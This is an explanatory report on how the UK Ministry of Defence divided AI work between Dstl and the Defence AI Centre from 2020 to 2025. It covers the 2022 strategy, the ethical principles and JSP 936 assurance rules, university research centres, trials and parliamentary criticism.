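# Dstl's role in the UK Defence AI Strategy and the Defence AI Centre

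## How the 2022 strategy divided AI work between Dstl and the Defence AI Centre

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the research agency of the United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence (MOD). The ministry's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, published in June 2022, spread responsibility for military AI across several bodies, including Dstl and a new unit, the Defence AI Centre (DAIC). The centre's job was to promote, coordinate and support AI work across defence. It took its core staff from three existing organisations, including Dstl, so the laboratory and the centre were never wholly separate.

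### Dstl and its neighbours in the ministry

The government created Dstl on 1 July 2001, when it broke up the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. Until April 2017 Dstl ran as a trading fund, a public body that covers its costs from what its customers pay. It is now an executive agency of the Ministry of Defence (MOD), with its own chief executive and published accounts, but its funding is part of the sum that Parliament votes for defence. In its annual report for 2024/25, Dstl (2025) put its workforce at more than 5,000. The year before, it had delivered over £1 billion of science and technology for the first time. The MOD is its main customer, though the Home Office and other departments also use it. The MOD places half of its science and technology research budget with companies and universities, according to its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Ministry of Defence, 2022).

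Dstl was working on AI well before the 2022 strategy. In May 2021, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used a machine learning engine to help them plan during Exercise Spring Storm in Estonia. The engine processed data on terrain and surroundings. Dstl and the Army had developed it with industry, according to Dstl's *AI and data science*, and Dstl staff studied how the soldiers used it and what led them to trust it. The same year, Dstl and its contractors tested AI applications aboard a Royal Navy destroyer and a frigate during a NATO exercise, to help crews detect a supersonic missile earlier and choose a response. That trial followed almost ten years of research. Dstl also had an AI Laboratory by 2020, and in 2022 it opened an AI and data science unit at the National Innovation Centre for Data in Newcastle.

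Head Office is the ministry's central policy staff. The front line commands, which own and use most military capability, are the Royal Navy, the Army, the Royal Air Force and the joint command, which was called Strategic Command in 2022. Defence Digital, then part of Strategic Command, manages computing and networks, and Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S) buys and supports equipment. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU) is a policy team that the ministry created in 2018 to help it adopt these technologies quickly.

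### From announcement to operation, 2020 to 2022

Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, announced the centre on 19 November 2020 as part of a £24.1 billion increase in defence spending over four years. In *PM statement to the House on the Integrated Review*, Johnson (2020) promised "a new centre dedicated to Artificial Intelligence", an RAF Space Command and a further £1.5 billion for military research and development. He did not specify the centre's location, budget or staffing.

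In *Unpacking the UK’s Newly Announced Centre on Artificial Intelligence*, Trevor Taylor, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, tried to work out what the centre might be for. He could not establish whether it would sit inside the MOD, or whether the ministry or Downing Street had wanted it. He listed seven defence bodies that were already dealing with AI and that the centre would have to fit in with, including Dstl's AI Laboratory and an AI Centre of Expertise in Defence Digital. He also pointed out that in Britain the individual services take the lead on how to spend defence money, and nothing guaranteed that their budget holders would understand what AI could offer. The American equivalent, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, did some of its own research. Taylor thought the British government might doubt its ability to attract the right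 people and prefer to outsource the work, but the ministry ended up borrowing researchers from Dstl.

The plan became firmer with the Integrated Review of security, defence and foreign policy, which the UK government published as *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021). The name was still not settled, and in its *Integrated Review* video on the future of defence, the government promised "a new agency to develop artificial intelligence". The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre dates its establishment to the review and the start of its operations to 2022.

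It is less clear when in 2022 the DAIC began operating. In section 2.2.3 of the strategy, the ministry reports that the DAIC "achieved initial operating capability in April 2022", meaning that it could begin useful work although it was not yet complete. But in section 6.1, under immediate priorities, the ministry undertakes to deliver the DAIC "as an Initial Operating Capability", with particular emphasis on links to industry and academia. Read literally, the ministry was promising in June something it had finished in April. The most likely explanation is that the list of priorities was written before April and nobody updated it. It is also possible that officials regarded the centre as running internally while its outside links were still unfinished. On 31 July, Defence Digital announced in a further notice, *The Defence AI Centre* (2022), that the centre was "now operational".

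Some of the work began before any of these dates. Dstl's part of the centre, an experimentation hub called DAIC-X, dates from 2021, according to Crown Commercial Service's *Defence AI Centre Agile Delivery Partner*, a 2023 tender notice. In May 2022, a month before the strategy came out, teams from across the centre met to show one another their projects, which included uncrewed ground vehicles and drones that could navigate more covertly towards a target. The centre seems to have started piecemeal, and April 2022 is best read as when the ministry judged that enough of it existed.

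### Objectives, and the line between AI Now and AI Next

Jeremy Quin, the Minister for Defence Procurement, published the strategy on 15 June 2022. It has four objectives:

- to make the MOD "AI ready", through changes to skills, policies, data and computing;
- to adopt and exploit AI "at pace and scale";
- to strengthen the British companies and universities on which defence AI depends;
- to shape the global development of AI in favour of security, stability and democratic values.

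Alongside the strategy, Quin (2022) released "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", a policy paper on the ethics and control of military AI. The ministry counted more than 200 AI-related research and development programmes already under way in defence, on subjects from swarming drones to predictive maintenance.

Much of the division of labour follows from the ministry's distinction between AI Now and AI Next. AI Now is mature AI that is available quickly and needs little or no adaptation for military use, such as software for managing money, staff, logistics and maintenance, and tools that fuse data for intelligence work. AI Next is next-generation and "generation after next" AI that still needs research and development, such as AI that runs on the sensor itself, systems that can register their own uncertainty, and machine common sense. Some technologies were bound to move from AI Next to AI Now.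 The strategy came out five months before ChatGPT, and offices could soon buy conversational AI off the shelf.

The ministry delegates AI Now to business units, which identify the projects that suit them, and to local teams, which buy or develop the products, preferring techniques that have already worked in the private sector. AI Next carries more technical and policy risk, so the ministry expected to lead it centrally and to drive it, "at least in the first instance", through the defence science and technology programme. The ministry's starting assumption was that most AI Now technology could be open to global competition, whereas AI Next would probably need stronger protection and perhaps a guaranteed UK source.

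### Who does what under the strategy

"There is no single overall owner for AI in Defence," the ministry wrote. Head Office sets policy and strategy, defines targets for military capability and directs a few key programmes. The commands and other business units pursue the AI most relevant to them. Top Level Budgets, the ministry's main budget-holding organisations, or individual equipment programmes are responsible for most delivery. Strategic Command makes sure that AI-enabled systems work together across land, sea, air, space and cyber, and the ministry's Chief Information Officer provides common networks and tools. If the Navy wants AI in a ship's combat system, for example, the Navy or the ship's equipment programme would ordinarily be responsible for delivering it, rather than Dstl or the DAIC.

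The DAU and the DAIC jointly keep defence AI work coherent. The DAU covers policy on behalf of the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. It defines and oversees the frameworks that govern how defence develops, adopts and uses AI, including ethical approaches and risk thresholds.

The DAIC is responsible for the technical side, and the ministry described its role in three ways. As "the focal point for AI R&D and technical issues", the DAIC organises activity across defence and provides central services and tools. As "technical coherence authority", it determines which capabilities the country needs to hold in-house or onshore, explains to leaders what AI can and cannot do for them, and passes lessons from one project to the next. It is also itself a delivery agent for AI problems that are strategic, joint or cross-cutting.

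These roles came with limited authority. The ministry gave the DAIC no control over the commands' spending and left the existing authorities for safety regulation and security accreditation broadly as they were. The centre was to exert its influence largely through documents. An AI Technical Strategy would bring together the standards, tools, platforms and assurance requirements that projects must apply. Assurance means gathering evidence and arranging it into an argument that shows how far a system can be trusted. A Practitioner's Handbook would spread good practice among leaders, developers and buyers, and a Concept Playbook would set out promising uses of AI.

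Dstl's share of the work takes up much less space in the strategy. Its name appears only three times in the running text: as a source of staff for the DAIC, as the owner of the new laboratory in Newcastle and, in brackets, as the leader of longer-term work. The last mention, which matters most, comes in a passage on the AI "lifecycle". This runs from generation-after-next research and AI Next capability demonstrators, both led by Dstl, to AI Now products that users can have quickly. A capability demonstrator is a working system that shows what a technology could do for the forces, but they cannot order it as equipment. The DAIC is to help research teams along this path. After the research stage, "other elements" of the ministry's research and development system are to test, integrate and deploy the results. The ministry did not specify when Dstl should hand over a demonstrator or who would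 pay for it afterwards.

### The centre's three functions and its federated staff

The DAIC describes its functions as championing, enabling and innovating. Championing means promoting the understanding and use of AI across defence. Enabling means giving other teams common services, good practice and access to experts so that they can adopt AI locally. Innovating means developing, delivering and scaling AI projects that bring a strategic advantage.

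The strategy describes the third function in two ways. In its numbered list, the DAIC is to "enable and coordinate" the development, delivery and scaling of AI projects, which suggests that other people build them. In a box a few paragraphs later, the DAIC develops, delivers and scales projects itself, and the ministry calls it "an enabling and delivery unit". It could do both, but the second reading has better support because "delivery agent" is among the centre's roles. Helping many projects requires different staff from building a few, and the strategy gives no staffing figure or budget for the centre that would show which it would mainly do.

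The ministry also gave the centre several smaller duties. It would house a Head of AI Profession, responsible for a skills framework and for careers. It would run an industry engagement team with secondees from private companies, and manage synthetic datasets for developers who could not access the real data. With the Joint Force Cyber Group, it would form the basis of a virtual "joint warfare centre" to deal with attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI.

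The DAIC drew its core team from three organisations: Defence Digital, where it formed part of a software organisation called the Digital Foundry; the Future Capability Group of DE&S, which explores new capabilities to inform the ministry's decisions; and Dstl's Cyber Information System Division. Each organisation also led part of the work. Air Commodore David Rowland, a serving officer, was chief of the centre in July 2022. Hugh Woodward, from DE&S, became head of its headquarters and strategy team in April 2023, according to DE&S's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre*. Sharing staff spared the ministry from building a new body from scratch when AI specialists were hard to recruit, but it made the centre dependent on three organisations with other work to do.

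### Where the two remits overlap

Dstl leads the long-range research, and the DAIC has a delivery role that Dstl does not formally have. But each also does some of the other's work, as the 2023 tender notice shows.

The notice splits the DAIC's project work between a research component and a delivery component. DAIC-X, led by Dstl, develops concepts quickly and experiments with the next generation of AI and autonomous systems. DAIC Ops, led jointly by Defence Digital and DE&S, integrates such systems and scales them up for operational use. When the notice came out, DAIC-X had three teams of three people, and DAIC Ops had twelve people, six of them in a team for deploying and maintaining machine learning models.

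Dstl was also the buyer. It wanted a contractor to supply teams to both components for two years, with an option for a third, and expected to split the resources evenly between them. The contract had a ceiling of £25 million, which Dstl could raise to £45 million, but Dstl did not guarantee to spend the £25 million, and the first task had a budget of only £1.2 million. When a bidder asked whether the job was mainly early discovery work that DAIC Ops would then deliver, Dstl replied that it covered the full cycle "from discovery to live". Dstl was therefore buying delivery as well as experiments. Holding the contract did not mean that Dstl ran the work, since the contractor's product development would still involve the leads of DAIC Ops, but the Crown Commercial Service notice is hard to reconcile with a role limited to research.

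Dstl had made a similar purchase before. When the strategy was launched, Say (2022) reported in *Strategy paper sets out AI plans for defence* that Dstl had awarded Kainos, a company based in Northern Ireland, £7 million to carry out AI experimentation. That summer, Steven Meers, who led Dstl's technical strategy for AI, described the DAIC as supporting AI products "across the full delivery lifecycle", from experimentation to operation.

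If the DAIC is the focal point for AI research and development, it also has a claim to the field that Dstl leads. Dstl meanwhile kept its own AI research programme and was setting up new research centres with universities, including the one described in Dstl's *Launching the Defence Centre for AI Research* (2022). The two claims are compatible if "focal point" means a place where people go for advice and coordination, which is probably what the ministry intended. A company with a new idea could still reasonably wonder which organisation to approach. The roles of Head Office and the DAIC overlap as well. The ministry gives Head Office the task of ensuring "overall programmatic coherence", but a few pages later it proposes to manage that coherence, for AI Now, through the DAIC.

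AI systems are hard to test by traditional methods, partly because it can be difficult to explain why they reach a decision. The ministry treated this as a significant risk to the whole strategy. It named Head Office, the DAIC, DE&S and the Defence Safety Authority, its safety regulator, to establish a framework for testing, assurance, certification and regulation. It did not include Dstl, although Dstl claims expertise in testing and evaluation.

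The ministry may not have named Dstl because a framework of this kind sets rules, and Dstl is neither a regulator nor the buyer of most equipment. Dstl's presence in the DAIC through its staff is a weaker explanation, since DE&S also has staff there and the ministry still named it separately. The ministry did expect its science and technology programme to work on new testing methods, with digital models and simulations. Dstl could therefore shape the methods without a named part in writing the rules for their use.

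### Promises with dates

Most of the strategy's commitments begin with "we will" and have no deadline, but a few are specific enough to check later.

| Commitment | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Formal response to the strategy | Front line commands, functional owners, Top Level Budgets and enabling organisations | Within six months of publication, so by mid-December 2022 |
| Cloud hosting for data at Secret | The ministry, with no body named | End of 2022 |
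| Cloud hosting for data above Secret | The ministry, with no body named | End of 2024 |
| AI stocktake | Defence Technology and Innovation Board | Every year |
| Refresh of the strategy, with a review of plans across defence | The DAU, under the same board | After two years, so around June 2024 |

Operational AI often relies on sensitive data, but in June 2022 the ministry had cloud hosting only for data up to Official Sensitive, which is below Secret. Until the Secret cloud arrived, teams could not count on large-scale computing power for the data that mattered most in operations.

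The Second Permanent Secretary and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, were to co-chair the board and own an implementation plan setting out who was responsible for what. The ministry did not commit to publishing that plan, the formal responses or the annual stocktakes, so outsiders depended on what ministers and officials chose to disclose. None of the dated commitments is assigned to Dstl or the DAIC by name. The DAIC's technical strategy was an immediate priority but had no deadline, and Dstl's demonstrators had no set number or date.

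## Research centres, trials and safety rules, 2022 to 2024

### The principles in "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible"

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence policy paper that Quin released with the strategy, explains how the ministry meant to use AI widely without losing public consent. Officials wanted to "enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI, which they compared to electricity. Planners of a major military system do not start by asking whether electricity will make it unsafe, and engineers deal with that question during design, manufacture and use. Similarly, the ministry would not reject AI ideas at the drawing-board stage. It would rely on its processes to make the results safe and responsible, though it accepted that some concepts might prove impossible to deliver responsibly.

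The comparison only goes so far. Electricity behaves predictably, and the ministry itself warned that AI systems may not, particularly in new surroundings or as they learn. The approach therefore depends heavily on the quality of the processes, and in June 2022 the ministry had not yet written the ones specific to AI. What it had was five principles, which apply to every use of AI from the back office to the battlefield:

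- Human-centricity: teams must assess a system's good and bad effects on everyone it touches, including the targets of military action. The ministry adds that it might sometimes be unethical not to use AI.
- Responsibility: humans must answer for what a system does, and the ministry must define how they control it. Nobody may deploy a system without clear lines of accountability.
- Understanding: people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role. The ministry accepts that some "black box" models are difficult to explain fully, but it must be able to audit either the system or its outputs.
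- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must look for unexpected biases and harms and reduce them, both at launch and when a system learns, changes or moves to a new use.
- Reliability: systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", and teams must keep testing them against set limits.

The ministry developed the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body for the trustworthy use of data and AI. The CDEI's launch-day blog post, *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), gives a stricter version of the fifth principle, in which systems must also be demonstrably "safe", with regular monitoring, audit and evaluation. The CDEI was probably working from an earlier draft. The ministry covers safety in a separate part of its paper, under its existing regulator, which may be why it dropped the word from the principle.

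### Weapons, and the experts the ministry consulted

The ministry does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. It states that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. People may supervise a weapon in real time or set its operating limits in advance. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a human could react. Under this policy, a weapon could select and hit a target without anyone supervising it at the time if people had set suitable limits, and the ministry decides case by case which limits are suitable. It also reviews the legality of every new weapon, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires.

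The consultation behind the principles lasted more than 18 months and involved over 100 experts. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also wanted to hear from critics of defence. It held workshops in which people from universities, industry and the armed forces imagined future military uses of AI and possible government responses. The ministry also set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel under its Second Permanent Secretary, Laurence Lee. Its members included Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, and Mariarosaria Taddeo of the University of Oxford, who was also Dstl Ethics Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science.

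The panel had met three times by June 2022 and had only an advisory role. According to the Ministry of Defence, it was not involved in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety. Its scrutiny therefore makes the five principles more credible, but not the passage on weapons, the most contested part of the paper.

### How JSP 936 turned the principles into requirements

The ministry took about two years to turn the principles into rules. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record officials telling the panel that they had "recently" issued the rules internally. In November, the ministry published a public version of the first part, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known in defence as JSP 936 after its number in the series of Joint Service Publications. The DAU and the DAIC manage it together.

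JSP 936 applies to all MOD staff who develop or use AI, including researchers working on the least mature technology, so it covers Dstl's early-stage work. It applies to planning aids, language models used in human resources, and software that recognises objects in surveillance footage. The ministry left out public search engines, predictive text on phones and low-risk office tools.

A team that wants software to pick out vehicles in drone footage, for example, must take legal advice at the start, identify everyone the software could affect and assess the impact on each group. It must carry out an ethical risk assessment and repeat it if the project changes materially. For every setting in which the forces will use the software, the team must record where humans exercise control and who is accountable.

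The list of engineering requirements is just as long. The team must define the conditions in which the software should work, such as the weather, the terrain and the type of camera. It must set performance targets and analyse hazards and security threats. It must keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, and record where all of it came from. The tests must cover the full range of conditions, including the extremes, and show that the software behaves safely outside that range. Once the software is in use, somebody must monitor its performance and its surroundings.

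The level of approval rises with the ethical risk:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The Top Level Budget organisation, which may delegate |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |

The rating combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. The ministry bases approval on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This is common practice in risk management, but it is lenient for a new technology, because a team can lower its rating with safeguards that have little or no record in service. AI in weapons merits "special attention" under the rules. However, as the ministry words it, a weapons project goes to the DAU, and so can reach the Second Permanent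 Secretary, only if its ethical risk is high enough to need top-level ownership.

Each Top Level Budget organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who makes sure that all its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. The organisation's executive board must also send the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement, with evidence that an auditor could check. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) was the first report on the RAISOs' work.

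The RAISO also has duties when a system passes from development to operations. The RAISO on the development side must ensure that the receiving organisation has accountability arrangements in place, and the new RAISO must understand and accept the risk. The 2022 strategy was vague about the handover from Dstl to the forces. JSP 936 specifies who takes on the ethical risk, but not who pays for the handover.

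In its cover note, the ministry called JSP 936 "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It told teams that could not yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. It also had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. According to the entry for *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* on a military ethics website, the framework for rating ethical risk is in Part 2, which is not open to the general public. Outsiders can therefore see who approves a severe risk, but not the criteria for rating it as severe. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) later reviewed the requirements of Part 1 and the practical challenges of implementing them.

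### Dstl's guide to assurance

Dstl was working on the evidence problem before the strategy came out. In October 2021 it published a "Biscuit Book", one of a series of short guides for reading over tea and a biscuit. Dstl wrote the guide, which is not binding, for the people it works with, including partners and suppliers.

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains how to assemble evidence and argument into an assurance case. Some evidence comes from how developers built the system and some from testing the finished product. Dstl wants evidence against the system as well as for it, and advises that a team that finds no evidence against it probably has not looked hard enough.

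With conventional software, engineers break a broad requirement into precise smaller ones and test each of them. Machine learning interrupts this process because the training data contains part of the requirement. A developer who wants software to recognise cats specifies this largely through thousands of labelled pictures, and nobody can trace that requirement line by line into the finished model. A high score on test data only gives confidence in the model's performance on that data.

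Dstl suggests dividing an AI system's possible inputs into groups. The widest group is everything the software can accept, much of which is nonsense. Within it are the inputs to expect in operation, including those from faulty equipment, such as a broken camera, and from attackers. A team can then concentrate its tests where its own system is most exposed. Engineers can also surround the AI with conventional software that detects a failed output and replaces it with a safe default, so that they need less confidence in the AI itself. They still need some, because a system that relies on the default most of the time, such as a vehicle that usually stays parked, is of little use.

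JSP 936 repeats much of this reasoning. The ministry warns about the same broken chain and also wants tests beyond normal conditions. It took its four properties of good data (relevant, complete, balanced and accurate) from a 2021 paper by Rob Ashmore, who worked at Dstl, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson. Dstl also cites the paper in its guide. Dstl's thinking thus influenced the rules, although the strategy had not named it as having a part in writing them.

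In 2021 Dstl described how much assurance a given risk requires as an "unanswered question". Three years later, the Ministry of Defence still set no figure. It told the people who own each risk to judge whether the evidence matched the reliance users would place on the system. That is probably the only workable rule for technology this varied, but two organisations could reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Dstl also helped create an online discussion tool that is meant to make project teams more aware of the five principles and includes an entry on *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*.

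### Two research centres with universities

Within a month of the strategy, Dstl had announced two research centres. It announced the first, the Defence Data Research Centre, on 23 June 2022. A consortium led by the University of Exeter won the competition for the centre, with support from the universities of Liverpool and Surrey and from the Digital Catapult, a technology innovation centre. The centre studies the state of the data that AI needs. Dstl (2022) said that projects can spend up to 80% of their time making data usable, and some never start because the data is so poor. The centre was to study such problems in areas including logistics and object tracking.

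The second centre followed on 14 July, in partnership with the Alan Turing Institute. Dstl first named it the Defence Centre for AI Research, the name used in ITPro's *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research*, but it soon became the AI Research Centre for Defence (ARC-D). Funding came through the ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser. Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) lists the research topics: training machines without vast amounts of data, AI in wargames, the limits of AI models, managing multiple sensors, human-centred AI, and ethics. Dstl expected each centre to create at least five to eight academic posts from September 2022.

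Published results are harder to attribute to either centre. One paper from the Turing, *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024), is about software agents that learn by trial and reward to defend computer networks. Dstl funded one of its authors, Alberto Caron, while GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, funded the Turing programme that supported the work. The paper shows that Dstl funded open research at the Turing, but it is weak evidence for ARC-D in particular. Dstl also funded a six-month study of whether a language model could reliably and securely answer questions about the large volumes of complex data generated by the wargame simulation Command: Modern Operations. The study matches one of ARC-D's topics but may have had no connection with the centre.

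The Turing has since reorganised or renamed its defence work at least once. By November 2025 it had a Defence AI Research Centre (DARe), which is mentioned in the University of Warwick's *New research consortium will use AI to support national security analysts*. In April 2026 it established another centre, AI for Data-Driven Advantage, according to a job advertisement (The Alan Turing Institute, 2026). It is unclear whether either centre continues ARC-D.

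### Experiments, and who ran them

Dstl also bought experiments from companies. Kainos, which won the £7 million contract of June 2022, worked with Faculty, an AI company, and Actica, a defence consultancy. Defence Online, a trade news site, reported that the contract would support up to 20 data science jobs and develop specialist roles in safe and ethical AI. Paul Kealey, the head of Dstl's Cyber and Information Systems Division, welcomed Kainos as "a brand new supplier" from the civil world.

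Faculty later gave its own account of its work for DAIC-X, the DAIC's experimentation hub. Faculty's *Demonstrating AI use cases to unlock new opportunities in UK Defence* describes four problems on which other methods had failed:

- programming automated behaviour into a drone;
- detecting objects in satellite images;
- using language models on open-source intelligence;
- classifying radio signals.

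Faculty reports that the project produced prototypes and laid the groundwork for a secure language model for the MOD. Faculty was the contractor, and its account is promotional, with no accuracy figures and no unit named as a user. Dstl called the prototypes "impressive" in the same account, so its specialists did value the software. There is no evidence that the forces adopted any of it.

Dstl's largest published data-gathering exercise of the period took place off the Hampshire coast in September 2023. Over five days, about 130 people and 13 vessels staged beach landings in front of more than 50 cameras and sensors. Participants moved as a military unit in one landing and left their boats in deliberate chaos in another, so that the data would cover a wide range of human movement. Chuter (2023), in *Britain unveils details on AI defense programs*, reported that American government laboratories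 also took part, as did companies such as BAE Systems and Thales. To address the shortage of usable data, the organisers collected visual, infrared, sonar and radar data, with notes on weather and sea state, for training future AI to recognise vessels and other objects.

When the ministry published details of the exercise on 31 October, it also reported on Motherlode, a tool much closer to everyday use. Motherlode predicts equipment failures in Royal Navy helicopters from past maintenance data, and the ministry planned to have it across the whole helicopter fleet by the end of 2023. It is an example of what the strategy calls AI Now, while the exercise, in which Dstl gathered data for systems that did not yet exist, is an example of AI Next.

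In practice, Dstl and the DAIC were often difficult to tell apart. In February 2023, Dstl issued a tender for a contractor to become a partner "integrated into DAIC". The Crown Commercial Service notice lists two Dstl sites, Porton Down and Portsdown West, as the places of work, though the contractor's staff could do about 80% of the work elsewhere. They would work alongside MOD officials, Dstl specialists and other contractors. The Defence Data Research Centre at Exeter was also linked to both organisations. Glen Hart of Dstl called it an addition to the DAIC, while the centre lists the DAIC as a supporter of its consortium and describes its purpose as improving Dstl's use of data science and AI.

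The tender also applied the ethical principles to suppliers before JSP 936 existed. Bidders had to show that they had delivered AI in line with the principles, or had a strategy for doing so. This criterion carried 10% of the marks for essential skills. Essential skills made up 10% of the technical competence score, which made up 60% of the final mark. As a separate criterion, ethics was therefore worth 0.6% of the final mark, although it counted for more in the shortlisting.

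### The DAIC's playbook, events and trials

The DAIC's main public document in this period was the Defence AI Playbook of January 2024, apparently a successor to the Concept Playbook that the strategy had promised. It was cautious about language models. In a comment beneath the blog post by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, William Kennedy-Long quoted an abridged passage in which the ministry called them a new technology whose risks "are not well understood" and warned about information security in cloud-hosted models. Kennedy-Long objected that language models go back decades, which is true of the research, but the security concern was reasonable and helps to explain the interest in private models. Dstl cited better privacy and control of data as a reason for using a separate model in its wargame study, and Faculty's groundwork was for a secure model of the ministry's own.

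Much of the DAIC's other visible activity was bringing people together. According to Defence Online, more than 70 AI companies presented their work at the first DAIC Connect, which the centre organised with the business network Chief Disruptor. The DAIC also lists an industry day and a hackathon with robot dogs among its news. These events fit its role of championing AI, but attendance figures give little indication of whether the forces bought anything afterwards.

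Dstl had a leading part in the joint trials under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK hosted the first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy in 2023. In a later trial called TORVICE, Dstl and the British armed forces worked with the other two countries to find and fix weaknesses in robotic vehicles and their sensors. In December 2023 Paul Hollinshead, Dstl's chief executive, called Dstl "a key contributor" to the AUKUS technology programme and said it played a vital part in the DAIC. The DAIC's news page includes AUKUS trials and an agreement on AI between Dstl and Google Cloud, so some of the achievements it lists are Dstl's.

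### SAPIENT, from research to standard

SAPIENT, a way of connecting sensors that the ministry described in the 2022 strategy, went further than most of this work. Dstl developed it with industry, and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, shared the early funding. In a traditional system, cameras and radars send their raw output to a control room, where operators have to watch all of it. A SAPIENT sensor instead identifies what it has probably detected and sends a short message, for example that there is a drone at a certain position. A central module combines the messages and can direct other sensors, such as by turning a camera towards a radar contact. Because every sensor uses the same message format, a buyer can mix products from different manufacturers and replace one without rebuilding the rest.

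The MOD adopted SAPIENT as its standard for counter-drone technology, and the British Standards Institution published the specification as BSI Flex 335. NATO countries have used it in exercises to connect counter-drone equipment from different makers. The forces still have to buy sensors that comply with it, however. SAPIENT is good evidence that Dstl's research can shape what the MOD buys, but weaker evidence that the 2022 arrangements work, because Dstl began developing it about a decade before the DAIC existed.

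## Parliament's criticism and the government's replies, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, three parliamentary committees examined defence AI or the digital programmes it depends on. The Commons Defence Committee held the broadest inquiry and concluded in January 2025 that the ministry said AI would transform warfare but still treated it as a niche interest.

### Earlier reports on digital programmes and weapons

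The Public Accounts Committee examines whether departments spend public money well, usually starting from an investigation by the National Audit Office. In February 2023 it reported on the ministry's digital strategy, which covers the networks, computing and data that AI projects need. It found that the ministry was "struggling to deliver its largest, most transformational digital programmes" and had no delivery plan for measuring progress, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025).

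Paul Lincoln, by then the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, gave a more favourable account in March 2024. He told MPs that the ministry had met 93% of the digital strategy's milestones in the previous year (House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2024). But he did not list the milestones, and the percentage gives them equal weight, although a delay to one, such as secure cloud hosting, can hold up many AI projects.

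The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee looked more narrowly at lethal autonomous weapons and whether the armed forces could use them safely, reliably and accountably. Its witnesses included Sir Lawrence Freedman, Emeritus Professor of War Studies at King's College London; Lincoln; James Cartlidge, the Minister for Defence Procurement; and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the deputy commander of Strategic Command. Computer Weekly reported that the committee's December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, found that the government had not lived up to the aspirations of its 2022 policy paper, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible".

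The government replied in February 2024 with the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, later told the Lords that the government agreed with the advice to proceed with caution (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). The government also supported the recommendations on high-quality datasets, better procurement of AI and research into future capabilities. The recommendation on datasets bears directly on testing, a link that Dstl's 2021 guide to assurance had explained.

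*Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by the campaign group Drone Wars, dismissed the government's reply as offering little new and "puffing up recent MoD activity". That criticism is fair on data and procurement, which the ministry had already promised in 2022 to improve. The ministry published its detailed requirements for data and testing, in JSP 936, only in November 2024, eleven months after the Lords reported.

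The ministry's position on human control did not change either. In March 2024 Cartlidge repeated to MPs the 2022 phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". He gave the example of Phalanx, a naval gun that, once the crew has switched it on, can respond to incoming munitions by itself within limits people have set. He also warned against "overly restraining" British development when adversaries might ignore international norms.

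### The Defence Committee's inquiry

A sub-committee of the Commons Defence Committee opened its inquiry in December 2023. It asked whether the ministry had set clear priorities for AI, what British industry could offer, and how the government could help companies take part in defence supply chains and AUKUS. It received 22 written submissions from companies, academics, think tanks and others, and took oral evidence on three days in February and March 2024. After the general election of July 2024, the new Defence Committee took over the evidence. It published its report on 10 January 2025, when most of the testimony was at least nine months old.

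Sir Jeremy Quin, who had published the AI strategy as a minister in 2022, was one of the MPs who questioned the ministry. He was not on the committee that approved the final report.

The sub-committee invited no evidence on ethics because its members did not want to duplicate a Lords report that had just covered lethal force in detail. This was a reasonable division of work, but it tilted the inquiry towards speed. The final report urges the ministry to take more risks, and the committee complained that JSP 936 contained little about speed. Having heard no evidence on whether the safeguards in JSP 936 were the right ones, the committee was poorly placed to judge how much speed to give up for them.

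### The "say-do gap" and the missing plan

The committee took the phrase "say-do gap" from its evidence. Keith Dear wrote in a submission that senior leaders often mentioned AI in speeches but rarely specified what they wanted to achieve, how, or by when. He thought this rewarded companies for "PowerPoint deep" pitches while they waited for funded contracts with clear specifications. The Adam Smith Institute, a think tank, contrasted the number of speeches with the very small number of AI contracts.

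Witnesses broadly agreed with the strategy's priorities but lacked a way to tell whether the ministry was meeting them. Simona Soare of Lancaster University pointed out that the ministry's implementation plan was not public. The committee asked for a new action plan with specific actions and measures of success.

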